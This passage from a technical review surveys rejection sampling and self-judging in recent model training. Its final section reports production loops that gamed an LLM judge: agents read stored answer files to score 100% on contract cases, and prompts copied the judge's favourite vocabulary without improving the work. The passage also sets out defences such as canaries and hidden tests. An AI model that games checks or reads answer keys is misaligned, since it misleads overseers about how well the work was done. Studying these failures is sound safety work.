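*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Meituan that operates desktop software by reading screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. A model generates the tasks and, for each one, a program that checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. The agent first trains briefly on about 1,000 example runs, then attempts these tasks, and its successful runs become training data. It makes more attempts at harder tasks than at those it solves reliably.

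A successful run can still contain useless clicks, so a judge model marks the redundant steps and the agent isn't trained on them. Xue and colleagues found that without strict filtering, the agent became fragile and could click the same spot endlessly. For impossible tasks, they remove all intermediate actions and keep only the reasoning and the final statement that the task failed.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this step raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model by 3.1 percentage points and that of a 72-billion-parameter model by 3.7 points. Training with DPO on the agent's mistakes then added about 3 more points to each, and a second cycle of both steps added just under 2. The team gives no error bars for these gains, although success rates vary even at temperature 0 because of network delays and other small disturbances.

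A separate experiment on the larger model used rejection sampling alone:

| Round | Training samples | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 226,000 | 6.8 points |
| 3 | 1 million | 8.1 points |

The amount of data grew along with the number of rounds, so the table doesn't show their separate effects. For the third round, the researchers retrained the original model on the samples from all three rounds, combining Llama 2's reuse of old samples with DeepSeek-R1's restart.

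The 32-billion-parameter model also showed forgetting. After the full training, its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to the general-purpose examples they had mixed in to prevent forgetting. The starting model normally reasons at length, but those examples contained no long reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter model, which started from a different base, lost only 1.5 points with the same kind of data.

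### When the second stage adds nothing

In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in mathematical proofs, to prove statements from physics. The model writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. This makes Lean a stricter verifier than an answer key, which a lucky guess can satisfy. The team includes two of RAFT's original developers.

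The training set had about 5,500 statements and the test set had 250. A test statement counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| SFT on proofs by people and other models | 27.6% |
| RAFT on the model's own correct proofs | 35.6% |
| RAFT, then 30 steps of GRPO | 35.6% |
| GRPO alone | 36.4% |

Reinforcement learning after RAFT did not improve the score, which moved between 34.8% and 36.0% over 30 steps with no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two stages may not both help when they use the same prompts, and note that developers usually choose different prompts for each stage.

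The differences among the last three rows are small. RAFT solved four more test statements than the original model and GRPO alone solved six more, gains that could easily be due to chance. The run after RAFT was also somewhat shorter than the main GRPO run, which would have taken about 43 steps at two passes through the data. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether combining the methods helps in general. The damage from ordinary SFT is clearer, since it led the model to solve 16 fewer statements. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to proofs written in a style unlike the model's own, a problem that RAFT avoids.

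A plausible explanation for the contrast with WebShop is that the prover had much less to learn from filtered fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began. It already wrote valid Lean, whereas Qwen3-4B was a general model that had to learn how to act in an online store.

### Merging specialists after reinforcement learning

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses rejection sampling to combine several models into one. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), by the company's OneRec Team, describes a language model that reasons about a user's history and then recommends videos, products, advertisements or live streams. Reinforcement learning on all four kinds of recommendation at once worked worse than training a separate specialist for each, apparently because the tasks interfered with one another.

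The team therefore trained four specialists with GRPO and had each one write recommendations with reasoning. It kept the samples that named an item the user later chose and whose reasoning wasn't inconsistent or otherwise poor. It then pooled these samples and used them to fine-tune a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the mixed data.

The measure below is recall at 64, the share of the user's actual choices that appear among the model's 64 suggestions.

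| Domain | Mixed reinforcement learning | Specialist | After rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.14% | 0.15% | 0.24% |
| Products | 3.79% | 3.87% | 4.19% |
| Advertisements | 5.86% | 7.39% | 7.50% |
| Live streams | 16.03% | 18.62% | 18.35% |

One model roughly matched or beat all four specialists. Rejection sampling mainly widened the range of good suggestions. The gains were much smaller for the single top suggestion, which became less accurate in three of the four domains when the model did not use reasoning. Training only on successes usually reduces variety, but these successes came from four different models, and the earlier reinforcement learning had already narrowed the policy.

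The team compared rejection sampling with on-policy distillation, in which the combined model writes its own samples and each specialist's probabilities provide the training signal. Distillation did better on live streams and rejection sampling did better on videos, with mixed results elsewhere. Only rejection sampling consistently produced better recommendations with reasoning than without it.

The reasoning improved less evenly. The team checked whether the items it mentioned were really in the user's history. For products, the share that were fell from 97.9% after the initial SFT to 83.3% after rejection sampling. The model also went through reinforcement learning between those two stages, so either that or rejection sampling could have caused the drop. Still, the filter evidently didn't prevent the model from inventing part of a user's history while reaching a correct recommendation.

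### Carrying reasoning into a clean model

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, Tencent's model for physical-world agents, uses the method between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage teaches the model to reason about images and actions. The resulting model then writes four responses to each question, and three filters determine what is kept.

1. The answer must score above a threshold that depends on the task. For locating an object, for example, the score is the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes.
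2. A language model checks that the reasoning is coherent, free of repetition and based on the image.
3. Questions on which the retained responses agree get priority, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

About a million examples remained. Tencent's researchers combined them with examples that contain only answers and fine-tuned the pretrained model once, starting from the version that had received none of this training. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, they trained two copies of the fine-tuned model, one on tasks with graded rewards and one on tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, and then merged them.

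The third filter could again fill much of the training set with easy questions. If it requires all four answers to be correct, a question that the model solves 90% of the time passes about 66% of the time, while one that it solves half the time passes about 6% of the time. The finished model averaged 65.6% on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2% for the best competitor of similar size, but the contribution of the rejection-sampling stage is unknown because the researchers don't report a version without it.

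### What the recipes leave out

In the table, a dash means that the developers give no figure where they describe the method.

| Model | Samples per prompt | Examples kept | Measured effect of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | About 600,000 | Mixed with the effect of other new data |
| EvoCUA | More for harder tasks | Tens of thousands of runs | 3.1 and 3.7 points |
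| PhysProver's RAFT version | – | – | 1.6 points |
| OneReason | – | – | 0.1 to 2.3 points of recall at 64 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 4 | About 1 million | – |

Only one row gives an exact number of samples, although that number largely determines how strongly selection can change a model. None of the measured effects was compared with the control Lambert recommends, a second copy of the model trained on randomly chosen samples. Some of the gains could therefore come from extra training or better formatting.

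Developers also choose which results to publish. Xue and colleagues ran over a thousand experiments, using more than a million hours of AI chip time, and published results from only a small fraction. A lab that tries rejection sampling and drops it has little reason to report it, so the published recipes probably make the method look more dependable than it is. These recipes are better evidence that a method can fit into a working system than that the system needs it.

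### Released models that score their own answers

Few developers have described a released model judging its own responses during training. The clearest cases are open-weight models, because the companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their training.

The developers of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used the model's own verdicts as feedback on open-ended questions, an approach they link to Constitutional AI. They had the model judge several times and took a vote of its verdicts. On RewardBench, which tests agreement with labeled preferences, voting over six verdicts raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

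Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K2 in 2025. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model writes several responses, compares them in pairs as a critic, and receives a reward based on the results. Three things anchor the critic:

- Preference data teaches the model to judge before reinforcement learning begins.
- Written rubrics state what a good response should do. Some cover general qualities such as clarity, and people write others for particular kinds of task.
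- Results on verifiable tasks keep updating the critic during reinforcement learning.

The third anchor is the only one that adjusts automatically as the policy changes, which addresses the main weakness of a frozen judge. But it assumes that a critic that gets better at recognizing correct solutions to math problems also gets better at recognizing good advice, which may not be true.

To counter known tricks, some of the rubrics penalize responses that open by complimenting the user or that explain why they are good. Moonshot's researchers warn that the rubrics may favor confident answers to ambiguous questions. Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in all five reward models they tested, so the rubrics may reinforce an error that judges already tend to make.

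The successor, Kimi K2.5 (2026), uses model-written judgments for coding and search agents as well as for chat, in addition to verifiable rewards. It uses several alternative rubrics to make any single one harder to exploit. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has published a comparison that replaces the self-judge with an outside judge and keeps everything else the same. Their reports show that self-judging can be part of training a strong model, but not how much it contributes.

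### When production loops optimize against a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of such a loop going wrong in daily use. The systems it describes reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code quality. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, and the loop kept the version with the best score, which often came from a language-model judge. These loops changed prompts, not the models' weights, but they selected by score, as RAFT does.

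Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure. Only some of them began with the judge.

- **A broken prompt won.** The optimizer replaced a code judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. That happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
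- **Agents read the answers.** Files from earlier tests contained the expected outputs. Agents that found them scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, but 68.1% once they had no access.
- **A wrong label removed a correct rule.** A data error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer deleted the instructions for catching such omissions, because they now seemed to cause mistakes.
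- **The prompt learned the judge's vocabulary.** Adding the judge's favorite terms to every explanation raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent was no better at finding defects.

After four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, its exact agreement with reference scores for 54 code repositories had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write an explanation before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%, but that is a gain of only five repositories, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. Before this change, the judge had given its score first, as Zhou's unreliable self-judge did.

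Wahi's remedy is to use the judge's advice without giving it the final decision. Agents run in an environment that contains no answers, and the model that proposes a change can't apply it. Simple programs reject any change that is too large, breaks the output format or tells the agent to search through files, even if a model has approved it. Some test cases stay hidden from the optimizer. Each test set can also include a "canary", a case whose official answer an agent would not reach through honest analysis, so a perfect score reveals cheating. The idea came from an accidentally faulty case that required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation.

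These checks intervened 13 times in about 50 iterations. Six of those interventions involved changes that a model had approved but that lowered the score when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi says in one place that a human reviewer discovered the placeholder prompt and in another that the automatic checks did. Wahi is also the sole author, studied one family of models, mostly in single runs on private systems, and did not remove the checks one at a time to compare their effects.

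The checks also depend on the judge more than the word "deterministic" suggests. On the contract tasks, a language model still produces the score that decides whether a change stays. A prompt that appeals to this judge without improving the work can also do well on the hidden cases, since the same judge scores them. Wahi says three of the eleven failures have no mechanical fix. One is that a judge can misjudge which problems matter most. In one case, it failed an agent for reporting an illegal three-year contract term instead of a stray semicolon.

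Most of these checks would also work for RAFT, where a program can inspect the selected responses before training and test the model afterwards. Mistakes are harder to undo with RAFT than in Wahi's system, which can delete a bad instruction and keep the good ones. A developer who finds an unwanted behavior in a fine-tuned model usually has to return to an earlier checkpoint, clean the data and train again.
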